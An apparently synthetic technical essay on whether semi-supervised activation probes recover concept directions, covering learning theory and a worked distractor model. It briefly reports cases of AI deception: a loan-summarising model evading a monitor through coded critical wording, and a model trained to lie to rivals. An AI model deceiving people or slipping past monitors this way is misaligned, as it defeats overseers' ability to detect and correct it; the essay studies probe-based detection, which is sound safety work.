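# Does semi-supervised training of activation probes recover concept directions?

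## Probes, concept directions and unlabelled activations

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer. The list for a given token at a given layer is an activation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen model to predict some property of the input or output text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is malicious. "Frozen" means that the model's weights don't change while the probe is trained.

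*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google runs in its Gemini models. The paper's probes had plenty of labelled examples. When a concept has few labels, researchers can add unlabelled activations to the training, but the probe might then learn the strongest structure in those activations instead of the concept. It is easy to confuse whether the probe predicts the concept with whether its direction is the concept's direction.

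### Fitting and scoring a probe

An activation is a vector $x$, with 1,600 entries in the older model GPT-2 XL and over 4,000 in the smallest Llama 2. A linear probe gives it the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where the weight vector $w$ is the probe's direction and the number $b$ shifts all scores up or down. A text has many tokens, so the researcher either picks one token's activation, often the last, or averages over all of them.

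There are two usual ways to find $w$. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled examples get a high probability of their own labels. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the version that Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use in *RAPTOR* minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises long weight vectors. Probing often has fewer labelled examples than dimensions, in which case some $w$ will usually separate the two classes perfectly. Without the penalty, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss by making that $w$ longer. Many different directions also separate the same few examples, and the labels provide no basis for preferring one. In ordinary logistic regression the penalty determines which direction is selected, while in semi-supervised training the unlabelled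 activations also influence the selection.

The other method, the difference-in-means probe, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive examples, giving $w=\mu_+-\mu_-$. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds its probes this way, using contexts where the model is being tested as positive examples and contexts that resemble real use as negative ones. Any feature that differs on average between the two labelled groups contributes to $w$, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

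A probe always has a direction, but that direction need not be a concept direction. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the model represents the concept, so that an activation's position along it tracks the concept and moving the activation along it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Practitioners move an activation by adding a multiple of a vector to it while the model runs, $x \leftarrow x+\alpha v$, which they call steering. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), for example, subtracting the direction for "located in England" from the activation of "London" and adding the direction for "located in France" can make the model place London in France.

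Researchers mostly score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every positive below every negative. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC depends on $w$ but not on $b$. That suits a study of directions, but it can overstate how well a probe would work as a monitor, which needs a threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. With the limit at 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

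### Why labels run short

Some concepts are easy to label. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect questions about building bioweapons. They used about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, which language models had written from a document setting out permitted and restricted content.

Deception is harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. In one of their cases, a model that summarises loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came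 to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The correct label depends on whether the model planned this or simply acquired a reflex, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell. Role-play also makes labelling difficult, because researchers often obtain deceptive transcripts by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deceit, and a model that plays along may not intend to deceive anyone.

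Truth is easy to label for statements such as "Paris is in France", but people can't check the answers to some questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that human labels for such questions contain errors, and that a model trained on them may imitate those errors or produce false claims that people rate highly.

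Unlabelled activations are much easier to obtain than labelled ones. The model computes them anyway whenever it processes text, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Semi-supervised training tries to make use of them by fitting a classifier to a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones together, the setting that *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (2023) treats as typical.

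### Four ways to use unlabelled activations

Write $u_j$ for the unlabelled activations. They can enter the training of a probe in four ways:

- A researcher can add to the labelled loss a second one that needs no labels because it rewards confident or mutually consistent predictions, and minimise $L_{\text{lab}}(w,b)+\lambda L_{\text{unlab}}(w,b)$.
- In self-training, the probe first learns from the labelled examples, then assigns each unlabelled one a pseudo-label, $\hat y_j=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot u_j+b)$, and the researcher refits it with the most confident pseudo-labels added to the training data, over and over.
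- A clustering method or mixture model, such as $p(x)=\pi N(x;\mu_1,\Sigma)+(1-\pi)N(x;\mu_0,\Sigma)$, can divide up all the activations first, after which the labels serve only to name the clusters.
- A method can learn a stock of feature directions $d_k$ without labels, so that $x\approx\sum_k z_k d_k$, and the researcher then uses the labels to choose among them.

Canavan and colleagues tried a loss with two parts. The labelled part used easy statements that one number is larger than another. The unlabelled part was the loss from contrast-consistent search (CCS), computed on the harder task of interest. CCS is a label-free method for finding a direction that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The researchers describe their approach as similar to semi-supervised learning but not quite an instance of it, because their labelled and unlabelled sets differ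 in difficulty rather than size.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a probe to at most 500 labelled pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and used it to pseudo-label up to 50,000 more pairs. After one round, they trained the language model, not the probe, on the resulting labels. If the probe had learned the wrong thing, its errors would therefore have affected the model's behaviour.

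Clustering texts before labelling them is an old idea in text classification. In *Mine the Easy, Classify the Hard*, Dasgupta and Ng (2009) sorted reviews into two clusters without labels, removing the most ambiguous reviews in steps until 500 remained. They then read ten reviews from each cluster and labelled the whole cluster positive or negative, according to the majority. This gave one positive and one negative cluster on all five of their datasets, but the resulting labels were right for 89.3% of the 500 film reviews and only 66.3% of the DVD reviews. Ten labels were enough to name a cluster, but they could not correct one that had formed partly around something other than sentiment.

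The best-known tool for learning features first is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Canavan and colleagues used a simpler method, taking up to 256 leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of the differences between paired unlabelled activations. They gave more weight to components with a higher AUROC on the easy labelled statements.

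The influence of the labels varies widely across these methods. When labels are used only to name two clusters, the direction is already fixed, and the labels determine only which cluster is which. They have much more influence when they are used to choose among 256 components. In a combined loss, their influence depends on $\lambda$ and on how strongly the unlabelled term affects the direction.

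### When clusters are not classes

Unlabelled activations can help train a probe only if an activation's position is related to its class. The standard assumption, called the cluster assumption, is that points in the same cluster share a label, so the boundary between classes runs through regions with few points. Where this holds, a few labels can be enough to classify many points.

Suppose a shop wants to separate satisfied customers from disappointed ones using its reviews of kettles and novels. The kettle reviews mention lids and limescale, while the novel reviews mention characters and endings. Grouping the reviews by wording therefore separates them clearly by product, with satisfied and disappointed customers in both groups. If the only labelled reviews happen to be two happy ones about kettles and two angry ones about novels, this split fits the labels perfectly even though it has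 nothing to do with sentiment.

Sentiment is the target concept, the property that the person training the classifier wants it to detect. Product type is a distractor, a feature in the data that is irrelevant to the target concept but easy to separate or high in variance. A feature's salience is how strongly it shows in the activations, measured where possible by the variance or separation it produces. This measurement matters because calling a feature salient only after a probe has learned it doesn't explain why the probe learned it.

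A problem similar to the one in the shop example occurs in real data. In *Topic-wise, Sentiment-wise, or Otherwise?* (2009), Dasgupta and Ng point out that most of the words in a film review are often about the plot. They represented documents by the words in them and split each collection in two along its most prominent dimension. This separated newsgroup posts on cryptography from posts on politics with 93.7% accuracy. It separated positive from negative reviews with 70.9% accuracy for films and 50.8%, about chance, for electronics. Often, a less prominent dimension captured sentiment better. When a person chose among the four most prominent dimensions by skimming lists of typical words, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 70.8% on DVDs and from 50.8% to 65.8% on electronics. A language model's activations may well arrange reviews differently from word counts, but in any representation, a method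 that looks for the strongest split will return that split even if it isn't the one wanted.

The assumption can also fail without a distractor. Galatolo and Beloucif plotted the activations of preferred and rejected answers and found two clouds that mostly overlapped, though their centres were clearly apart. A difference-in-means probe can use the difference between the centres, but a method that places its boundary in an empty region has no such region to use.

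### Three senses of recovering a concept

Say that one of these methods yields a probe with a high AUROC. Whether it has recovered the concept depends on how much the word "recovered" has to carry, and there are at least three senses, each stricter than the last:

1. Prediction on similar data: the probe predicts the concept on new examples that resemble its training data.
2. Prediction after decoupling: it still does so on data where a feature that went along with the concept during training no longer does.
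3. Alignment with the model's own direction: $w$ points along the direction that the model itself uses for the concept.

A probe can do well in one of the two predictive senses and badly in the other. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested probes on truthful answers that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave as an ordinary assistant and false answers that it gave in the role of a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the lie-detection probes from earlier work told the two apart with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. The paper also tested the probes on questions where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are 13 in round brackets and 11 in square ones. On these questions, all the earlier probes but one scored below 0.5, most of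 them below 0.2, and the exception was a probe that had ranked the role-play answers backwards. The probes' scores apparently depended a good deal on whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in the data used to train such probes.

The probe with the largest training set, nearly 130,000 responses, scored 0.032 on the formatting test, so a shortage of labels was not the problem. Training on a different kind of example helped. The team's own probe, whose training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, scored 1.000.

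Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a small game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label on every example, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could learn either one. For a Gemma model that reward training had taught to lie to every rival, such a probe ranked the true bit in rival conversations with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe fitted to labelled conversations of both kinds reached 1.000. It also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that the true bit could be read from the activations. Unlabelled rival conversations would help much less. They would add activations but no labels that distinguish the true bit from the answer the task calls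 for, so the probe would follow whichever is more strongly represented in the activations.

Even a perfect score after decoupling doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Jayabahu notes that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Accuracy also doesn't identify a unique direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly projected out the directions they had found and looked for more. The number of directions they found encoding deception ranged from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. Chanin and colleagues tested prediction and control separately on Llama 2. A linear classifier and a simple average of activations predicted with similar accuracy, 73% and 70%. When the same vectors were used to change the model's answer, the classifier's directions succeeded 69% of the time and the averages 55%.

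Most of the published evidence is about prediction, either on similar data or after decoupling. Testing alignment requires intervening on the model's activations and measuring how its output changes, and fewer studies of probes trained on unlabelled data do this.

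## What learning theory says about when unlabelled data help

Learning theory is about prediction on new data that resemble the training data. It has no theorems about the direction that a language model itself uses for a concept, so it can only tell us about a probe's predictions. It gives exact conditions under which unlabelled examples reduce prediction error. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) surveys about four decades of these results. The conditions are strict, and activations can violate them in several ways.

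### Inputs and the label rule

The joint distribution of activations and labels factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ describes which activations occur and how often, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the label rule, the probability of each label given the activation. Training a classifier requires estimating the label rule, or at least where that probability crosses one half, but unlabelled activations carry information only about $p(x)$. They therefore help only if $p(x)$ is linked to $p(y\mid x)$.

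Seeger (2000) made this exact in a Bayesian setting, which Mey and Loog review. Let $\mu$ be the parameters of $p(x)$ and $\theta$ those of the label rule, and suppose that they are independent before any data arrive. Given labelled pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and unlabelled activations $u_j$, the posterior is proportional to

$$\Big[p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]\Big[p(\mu)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\mu)\prod_j p(u_j\mid\mu)\Big].$$

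The $u_j$ appear only in the second bracket, which doesn't contain $\theta$, so however many there are, they don't change the posterior over $\theta$ given the labelled data.

In logistic regression, $w$ and $b$ describe only the label rule, so an ordinary logistic probe can't use unlabelled activations without an added assumption. A mixture of two Gaussians, one per class, already includes such an assumption, because its means and covariances determine both where the activations lie and which label each should get. Unlabelled activations therefore change the estimated label rule.

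Kääriäinen (2005) found a modest exception by considering all the classifiers that fit the labelled examples perfectly and using unlabelled data to measure how often each pair disagrees. If one of these classifiers is the true rule, a sensible choice is the one whose largest disagreement with any other is smallest. This method does not require clusters, but it improves the error bound by at most a factor of two.

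### Naming clusters that are already right

The most favourable case is the one that Castelli and Cover (1995) analysed in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples*. They assumed that the inputs come from a mixture $\eta f_1+(1-\eta)f_0$ in which each component is one class. They also assumed that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one set of components and weights in the permitted family could have produced it, and that there are infinitely many unlabelled examples. The unlabelled data then fix the two components completely, and all that remains is to decide which one is positive. By Mey and Loog's account, the error above the best possible after $n$ labels is at most

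$$\exp\!\Big(n\ln\big(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\textstyle\int\!\sqrt{f_1f_0}\,dx\big)+o(n)\Big).$$

The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 if they don't overlap at all to 1 if they coincide. With equally common classes and an overlap of 0.5, the leading term is $2^{-n}$, or about 0.001 after ten labels. Without such assumptions, the usual error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels.

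Their 1996 follow-up dropped the assumption that the mixing proportions are known but kept the component densities known, up to which class is which. Neither paper covers mixtures whose components aren't the classes, which Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) study in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*. They take any mixture learned from unlabelled data, whether or not it is correct, and ask how many labels are needed to match its $K$ regions to $K$ classes by majority vote. If the regions are equally common and fairly pure, roughly $K\log K$ labels are enough. For impure regions, the number grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which a region's correct label outnumbers any other label in it.

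Dasgupta and Ng's review clusters had accuracies of 89.3% on films and 66.3% on DVDs. If both clusters in each pair were equally impure, $\Delta$ would be about 0.79 for films and 0.33 for DVDs, and the bound on the number of labels needed to name the clusters reliably would be more than five times as large for DVDs as for films.

### The cluster assumption as a theorem

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, did without a mixture model. He fixed a density level $\lambda$, kept the region where $p(x)\ge\lambda$, and called each connected piece $T_j$ of that region a cluster. His version of the cluster assumption is that the more probable label is the same everywhere within a cluster. The labels inside it may still be mixed. The classifier takes a majority vote of the labelled points in each cluster, and if the clusters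 are known, its expected excess error on them is at most

$$2\sum_j\delta_j e^{-n\delta_j^2/2},\qquad \delta_j=\int_{T_j}|2p(y=1\mid x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The quantity $\delta_j$ is large when a cluster is both common and pure. For example, if two clusters each hold half the data and are perfectly pure, each $\delta_j$ is 0.5, and 40 labels bring the bound down to about 0.013. If a quarter of the labels throughout each cluster go against the majority, each $\delta_j$ is 0.25, and reaching the same bound takes about 138 labels.

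Unlabelled data help only inside the clusters. Where the density is below $\lambda$, the assumption doesn't link the inputs to the labels, so the error falls at the ordinary supervised rate, typically between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$. Rigollet therefore measures error only inside the clusters. A lower $\lambda$ brings more of the data inside, but it also makes the assumption stricter, since separate clusters may merge. He leaves $\lambda$ to the user because tuning it would use up labels.

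Merging is a concern for activations that form overlapping clouds, like those in Galatolo and Beloucif. A dense region that spans both classes has no single majority label, so the bound doesn't apply to it. In the kettle-and-novel example, the clusters are well separated, but the labels within each are split almost evenly, however many the shop collects.

### How wide the gap must be

Real clusters have to be estimated, and *Unlabeled Data: Now It Helps, Now It Doesn't* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) works out how much data this takes. The paper assumes that inputs come from several components, each with its own region and its own smooth label rule. The cluster margin $\gamma$ is the width of the gap between regions. In the full version, $\gamma$ can also be negative, in which case its magnitude is the width of an overlap. The paper compares a semi-supervised learner with a "clairvoyant" one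 that knows the regions in advance.

Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, restate the theorem for separate clusters with one label each. Let $N$ be the number of unlabelled points, $d$ the dimension and $\varepsilon(n)$ the clairvoyant learner's excess error. If

$$\gamma > C\left(\frac{(\log N)^2}{N}\right)^{1/d},$$

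then some semi-supervised learner has an excess error of at most $\varepsilon(n)$ plus a term of order $1/N+n\big((\log N)^2/N\big)^{1/d}$.

Unlabelled data improve the rate only when the margin between regions is wide enough to detect from the $N$ unlabelled points but too narrow to detect from the $n$ labelled ones. If the margin is wider, the labelled points already reveal it, and if it is narrower, even the unlabelled points are too few to locate the regions.

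The exponent $1/d$ makes the guarantee weak for high-dimensional activations. With a million unlabelled points, the expression multiplying $C$ is about 0.014 in two dimensions and about 0.998 in 4,000, where the points therefore help almost not at all. Reducing it to 0.1 in 4,000 dimensions would take more than $10^{4000}$ points. The guarantee covers regions of nearly arbitrary shape, and it is surely too pessimistic for activations that vary mostly along a few hundred directions. Epstein and Meir show how an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, can reduce the dimension while preserving some of the margin. Most probing methods instead assume a simple shape, such as a linear boundary or a pair of Gaussians. They need far less data, provided the assumed shape is right.

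### What happens when the model is wrong

When the mixture model is right, extra unlabelled data don't hurt in large samples. Zhang and Oles (2000) showed that the Fisher information, which determines how precisely maximum likelihood can estimate the parameters, is the sum of a labelled part and an unlabelled part. The unlabelled part can't be negative, and it is zero when $p(x)$ doesn't depend on the parameters of the label rule, as Seeger also pointed out.

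*When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows how unlabelled data help. The paper is about how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, but the algebra also applies to self-training. Each input is $x=y\mu+\xi$, where $y=\pm1$, $\mu$ is the direction that separates the classes and $\xi$ is noise of equal variance in all directions. The inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, and the labels form a vector $y$ with zeros where they are missing. The estimate of $\mu$ from the labelled data alone is $X^\top y$, up to scale. Scoring every input with the current estimate $\hat\mu$ gives soft pseudo-labels $X\hat\mu$, and refitting on them gives $X^\top X\hat\mu$, so each round of pseudo-labelling multiplies the estimate by $X^\top X$.

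On average $X^\top X$ is proportional to $\mu\mu^\top+\sigma^2I$. Multiplying by this matrix stretches vectors most along $\mu$, so every round turns the estimate towards the correct direction. This works because the class difference is the only source of extra variance in the model. If a distractor had more variance than the concept, the same multiplication would turn the estimate towards the distractor.

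Cozman and Cohen (2006) are the standard reference for the harm that a wrong model can do. Their chapter *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* is about generative classifiers, which model the inputs as well as the labels, and Mey and Loog cite it for the fact that unlabelled data can make performance worse. The likelihood shows how. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples have labels, maximum likelihood in large samples picks the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

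$$\rho\,\mathbb E[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)]+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E[\log p(x\mid\theta)] .$$

With a correct model, the true parameters maximise both terms. With a wrong model, the two terms can have different maxima, and as unlabelled examples are added, $\rho$ shrinks and the estimate moves towards the parameters that best describe the inputs. For example, if the model fits two Gaussians to reviews of kettles and novels, the best description of the inputs is one Gaussian per product. Training on a few labels alone might have given a mediocre sentiment classifier, but with a large unlabelled set added, the classifier accurately separates kettles from novels instead. More unlabelled data can't fix this, because the error comes from the wrong model rather than from noise.

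### How much is possible without an assumption

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, studied how much knowing $p(x)$ helps when nothing links it to the labels. They conjectured that, under the hardest labelling for each $p(x)$, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, which depends on the family of classifiers but not on $p(x)$. They proved the conjecture for simple classifiers on the real line, such as thresholds.

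Later work reviewed by Mey and Loog found the conjecture to be nearly right for noise-free labels when the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way). Darnstädt and colleagues (2013) showed that a supervised learner allowed twice the error needs at most about $\mathrm{VC}\times\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as many labels as a semi-supervised learner, where $\epsilon$ is the target error. The conjecture is false for families of infinite VC dimension, and it was still open for noisy labels and finite VC dimension when the survey appeared.

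The "constant factor" can be large because it may grow with the VC dimension, which is $d+1$ for linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions. For a probe on 4,000-dimensional activations, the theorem therefore allows a saving in labels by a factor of thousands. Golovnev and colleagues (2019) constructed cases where the saving is proportional to the VC dimension. Mey and Loog describe a simpler case with two classes on two concentric spheres. If unlabelled data reveal the spheres and each sphere is one class, two labels are enough, while a supervised learner needs more labels as the dimension rises. The negative theorems therefore allow large gains for probes, but only under some conditions. If every labelling of a finite set of inputs is possible, there is no gain, because labels on some inputs then carry no information about the rest.

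Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that whether unlabelled data help depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They assumed that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If the input causes the label, $p(x)$ therefore carries no information about $p(y\mid x)$, and unlabelled inputs don't help to estimate it. If the label causes the input, the two distributions are generally dependent, so unlabelled inputs can help. In medicine, for example, unlabelled records of symptoms could help to diagnose an illness because symptoms are its effects, while unlabelled records of risk factors shouldn't because those are its causes.

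Whether the label causes the activation depends on the concept being probed. The malicious intent behind a request influences its wording, and the wording determines the activation, so the label causes the input and unlabelled activations could help. When a probe predicts whether a model is about to give a false answer, the causation runs the other way, because the activation helps to produce the answer. The truth of a written statement fits neither pattern neatly, because the text determines both the activation and the label. Even when the label causes the input, unlabelled data may not help, because other things also affect the input, as when the wording of a review depends on the product as well as the reviewer's satisfaction.

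### Safe methods and their price

A more cautious aim is to never do worse than with the labelled data alone. Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, start from a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the labelled classes. Their method finds several quite different boundaries that also leave wide gaps in the unlabelled data. It treats each boundary's labelling in turn as the truth, then selects the boundary with the largest worst-case gain over the original classifier. If the true labelling is among the candidates, the selected boundary is at least as accurate on the unlabelled data as the original classifier. For activations, this means that one of the wide-gap boundaries must label every unlabelled example correctly for the concept.

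Loog (2016) removed the assumption by allowing for every possible labelling of the unlabelled points. His estimator never does worse than the supervised one, and for some models it almost always does better. But the guarantee covers likelihood on the data at hand, not accuracy, and it requires a generative model. Krijthe and Loog (2018) showed that no similar guarantee exists for discriminative methods, which model only the labels, when they use a steadily decreasing loss. Under mild conditions, some labelling of the unlabelled points always makes the semi-supervised version do worse than the supervised one. The usual probe uses the logistic loss, which is of this type, so it can't have such a guarantee.

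A more practical safeguard is to use labelled validation data to choose how much the unlabelled data count. Azizyan and colleagues (2013) studied a regression method in which a parameter $\alpha$ controls this, and $\alpha=0$ gives the supervised method. Choosing $\alpha$ on held-out labelled data adds a penalty of order $\ln n/n$, which is small for large $n$. But their analysis uses a validation set as large as the training set, so someone with twenty labels would have to hold out ten for validation. Mey and Loog conjecture that testing an assumption such as the cluster assumption probably takes as many labels as learning a good classifier directly. If they are right, a researcher with few labels needs other grounds for believing the cluster assumption.

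### Many partitions at once

Deep learning offers one reason for such a belief. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *Pruning the Unlabeled Data to Improve Semi-Supervised Learning*, note that unlabelled data often hurt classical methods but usually help deep networks, and suggest that the networks may map the data into spaces where the cluster assumption holds. To make image data more separable, they clustered it, trained a simple classifier on the clusters and discarded the 40% of unlabelled images about which the classifier was least confident. With three labelled images per class, this improved every semi-supervised algorithm they tried on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

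The evidence is good, but it comes from classifying images by the object they show, and clusters in a good image representation also tend to follow objects. A probe works on a frozen model that nobody trained to separate the target concept. If the model's activations clustered by topic, the same pruning would make the topics even easier to separate.

The activation for a statement may reflect its topic, language, length, tone and grammatical form as well as its truth. Any of these features can divide the activations into two groups with a sparse region between them. Ten independent binary features produce ten such partitions, which together split the activations into 1,024 small groups. Looking for a sparse region therefore doesn't favour the concept's partition over the others, and neither does the CCS loss, which any binary feature can satisfy.

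In Castelli and Cover's setting, labels are needed only to name the two sides of one partition, whereas here they are also needed to identify the partition. Balcan and Blum (2010) proposed a framework that fits this case. It scores each classifier by its compatibility with the unlabelled data, for example by whether its boundary avoids dense regions, and keeps only those that score well. The number of labels needed then depends on the complexity of the remaining set. If the concept's classifier isn't in that set, extra labels can't recover it. Derbeko and colleagues (2004) similarly built several clusterings of the same data and used labels to select among the resulting classifiers. In their bound, the penalty for having more candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number.

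A short count gives the same logarithm. Suppose that there are $m$ balanced binary partitions, that one of them is the concept's, and that the others are independent of it. Draw $n$ labelled examples at random. A wrong partition matches all the labels with probability $2^{-n}$, or $2^{1-n}$ if either side may be called positive. The chance that any wrong partition survives is at most $(m-1)2^{1-n}$, which is below $\delta$ once

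$$n\ge\log_2(m-1)+1+\log_2(1/\delta).$$

The number of labels needed is therefore about $\log_2 m$ plus a safety margin. For a thousand partitions and a 1% risk of error, 18 labels are enough. In the shop example, the four labelled reviews happened to agree with the product split, which random labels would do one time in eight.

Two complications raise the number of labels needed. First, the concept's partition may be noisy, meaning it disagrees with the label on some examples. A researcher then can't discard a partition at its first mistake and has to compare how often each one agrees with the labels. Second, other partitions may nearly match the concept's. For example, "sounds like an encyclopedia" might agree with "is true" on 95% of statements, so only labels on the other 5% help distinguish the two. The table gives numbers of labels that are enough, by the same kind of bound, to make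 the concept's partition the only best fit with 99% probability.

| Candidate partitions | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the concept, no noise | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| Independent, but the concept's partition matches only 90% of labels | 34 | 55 | 86 |
| No noise, but every rival agrees with the concept on 95% of inputs | 133 | 225 | 360 |

Going from ten candidates to a million raises the number of labels needed by a factor of less than three in every row. A single set of near-copies raises that number by more. If rivals differ from the concept on a fraction $q$ of inputs, ruling them out takes roughly $\ln(m/\delta)/q$ labels, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. In Jayabahu's conversations with allies, $q$ is exactly zero, so no number of labels from them could have distinguished the true bit from the answer the task calls for.

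The count also assumes that the researcher has the list of partitions and uses the labels to choose among them. Methods that use labels only to name clusters don't do this.

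## How a distractor captures a probe: a worked model

Learning theory doesn't show what happens to a probe's direction when the theory's assumptions fail. In a model with only two coordinates, we can follow the direction step by step. The example below is an illustration, and its numbers are calculated rather than measured in a language model.

### Two coordinates

Let an activation have the coordinates

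$$x_1=y+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x_2=3s+\varepsilon_2 .$$

Here $y=\pm1$ is the target concept and $s=\pm1$ is a distractor. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are Gaussian with variance 1. In the shop example, $y$ is the customer's satisfaction and $s$ is the type of product.

The best possible probe uses $x_1$ alone and is right 84% of the time. The sign of $x_2$ predicts the distractor correctly 99.9% of the time. The total variance is $1+1=2$ along the concept coordinate and $9+1=10$ along the distractor coordinate.

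Methods that use only the unlabelled activations therefore find the distractor. The first principal component is the $x_2$ axis. Two-means clustering chooses two centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Splitting the data at $x_2=0$ reduces this average from 12 to 3.0, while splitting at $x_1=0$ reduces it only to 10.6. Both methods score 50% on the concept.

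### From a few labels to the distractor

Suppose a researcher has four labelled examples of each class and fits a difference-in-means probe, with its boundary through the centre of the data. Along the concept coordinate, the true gap between the class means is 2. Along the distractor coordinate, the true gap is zero, but the variance is 10 and each class mean comes from only four examples. The estimated gap along the distractor therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/4+10/4}=\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. An error of one standard deviation gives $w=(2,\sqrt5)$, which makes an angle of 48° with the concept axis.

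At a tilt of $\theta$, the probe's accuracy on the concept is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\cos\theta+3\sin\theta)+\Phi(\cos\theta-3\sin\theta)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is for examples where $y$ and $s$ have the same sign, and the second for those where they differ. At 48° the probe gets 99.8% of the first group right and only 6% of the second, which averages to 53%. Its output matches the distractor 97% of the time.

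Suppose the researcher now uses this probe to pseudo-label an unlimited supply of unlabelled activations, then takes the difference in means again. The new direction is proportional to $\mathbb E[x\,\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x)]$. Nearly all the pseudo-labels follow the distractor, so the two pseudo-labelled groups differ by 5.8 along $x_2$ and by less than 0.3 along $x_1$, which puts the probe at 87° from the $x_1$ axis after one round.

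Starting with 100 labels per class delays this by one round:

| Labels per class | Stage | Tilt | Accuracy on the concept | Agreement with the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Labels only | 48° | 53% | 97% |
| 4 | After one round | 87° | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | Labels only | 12.6° | 79% | 66% |
| 100 | After one round | 46° | 54% | 96% |
| 100 | After two rounds | 87° | 50% | 99.9% |

The second case is more worrying in practice because the starting probe was good. With 200 labels, a researcher would have had a probe with nearly the best possible accuracy, and self-training would have ruined it.

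Keeping only confident pseudo-labels doesn't help here. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) proves that rejecting low-confidence examples can improve this same averaging method when the class difference is the only structure in the data. In our model, much of the confidence comes from the distractor. If we start from the 12.6° probe, scale it to length one and drop every example with a score between −1 and 1, the first round gives a probe at 48° instead of 46°.

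### When the concept axis is stable

Whether self-training drifts depends on what happens to a very small tilt. Take $w=(1,\delta)$ with $\delta$ close to zero. Let $V$ be the distractor's total variance and $f$ the density of the concept coordinate, so that $f(0)$ is the density at the boundary.

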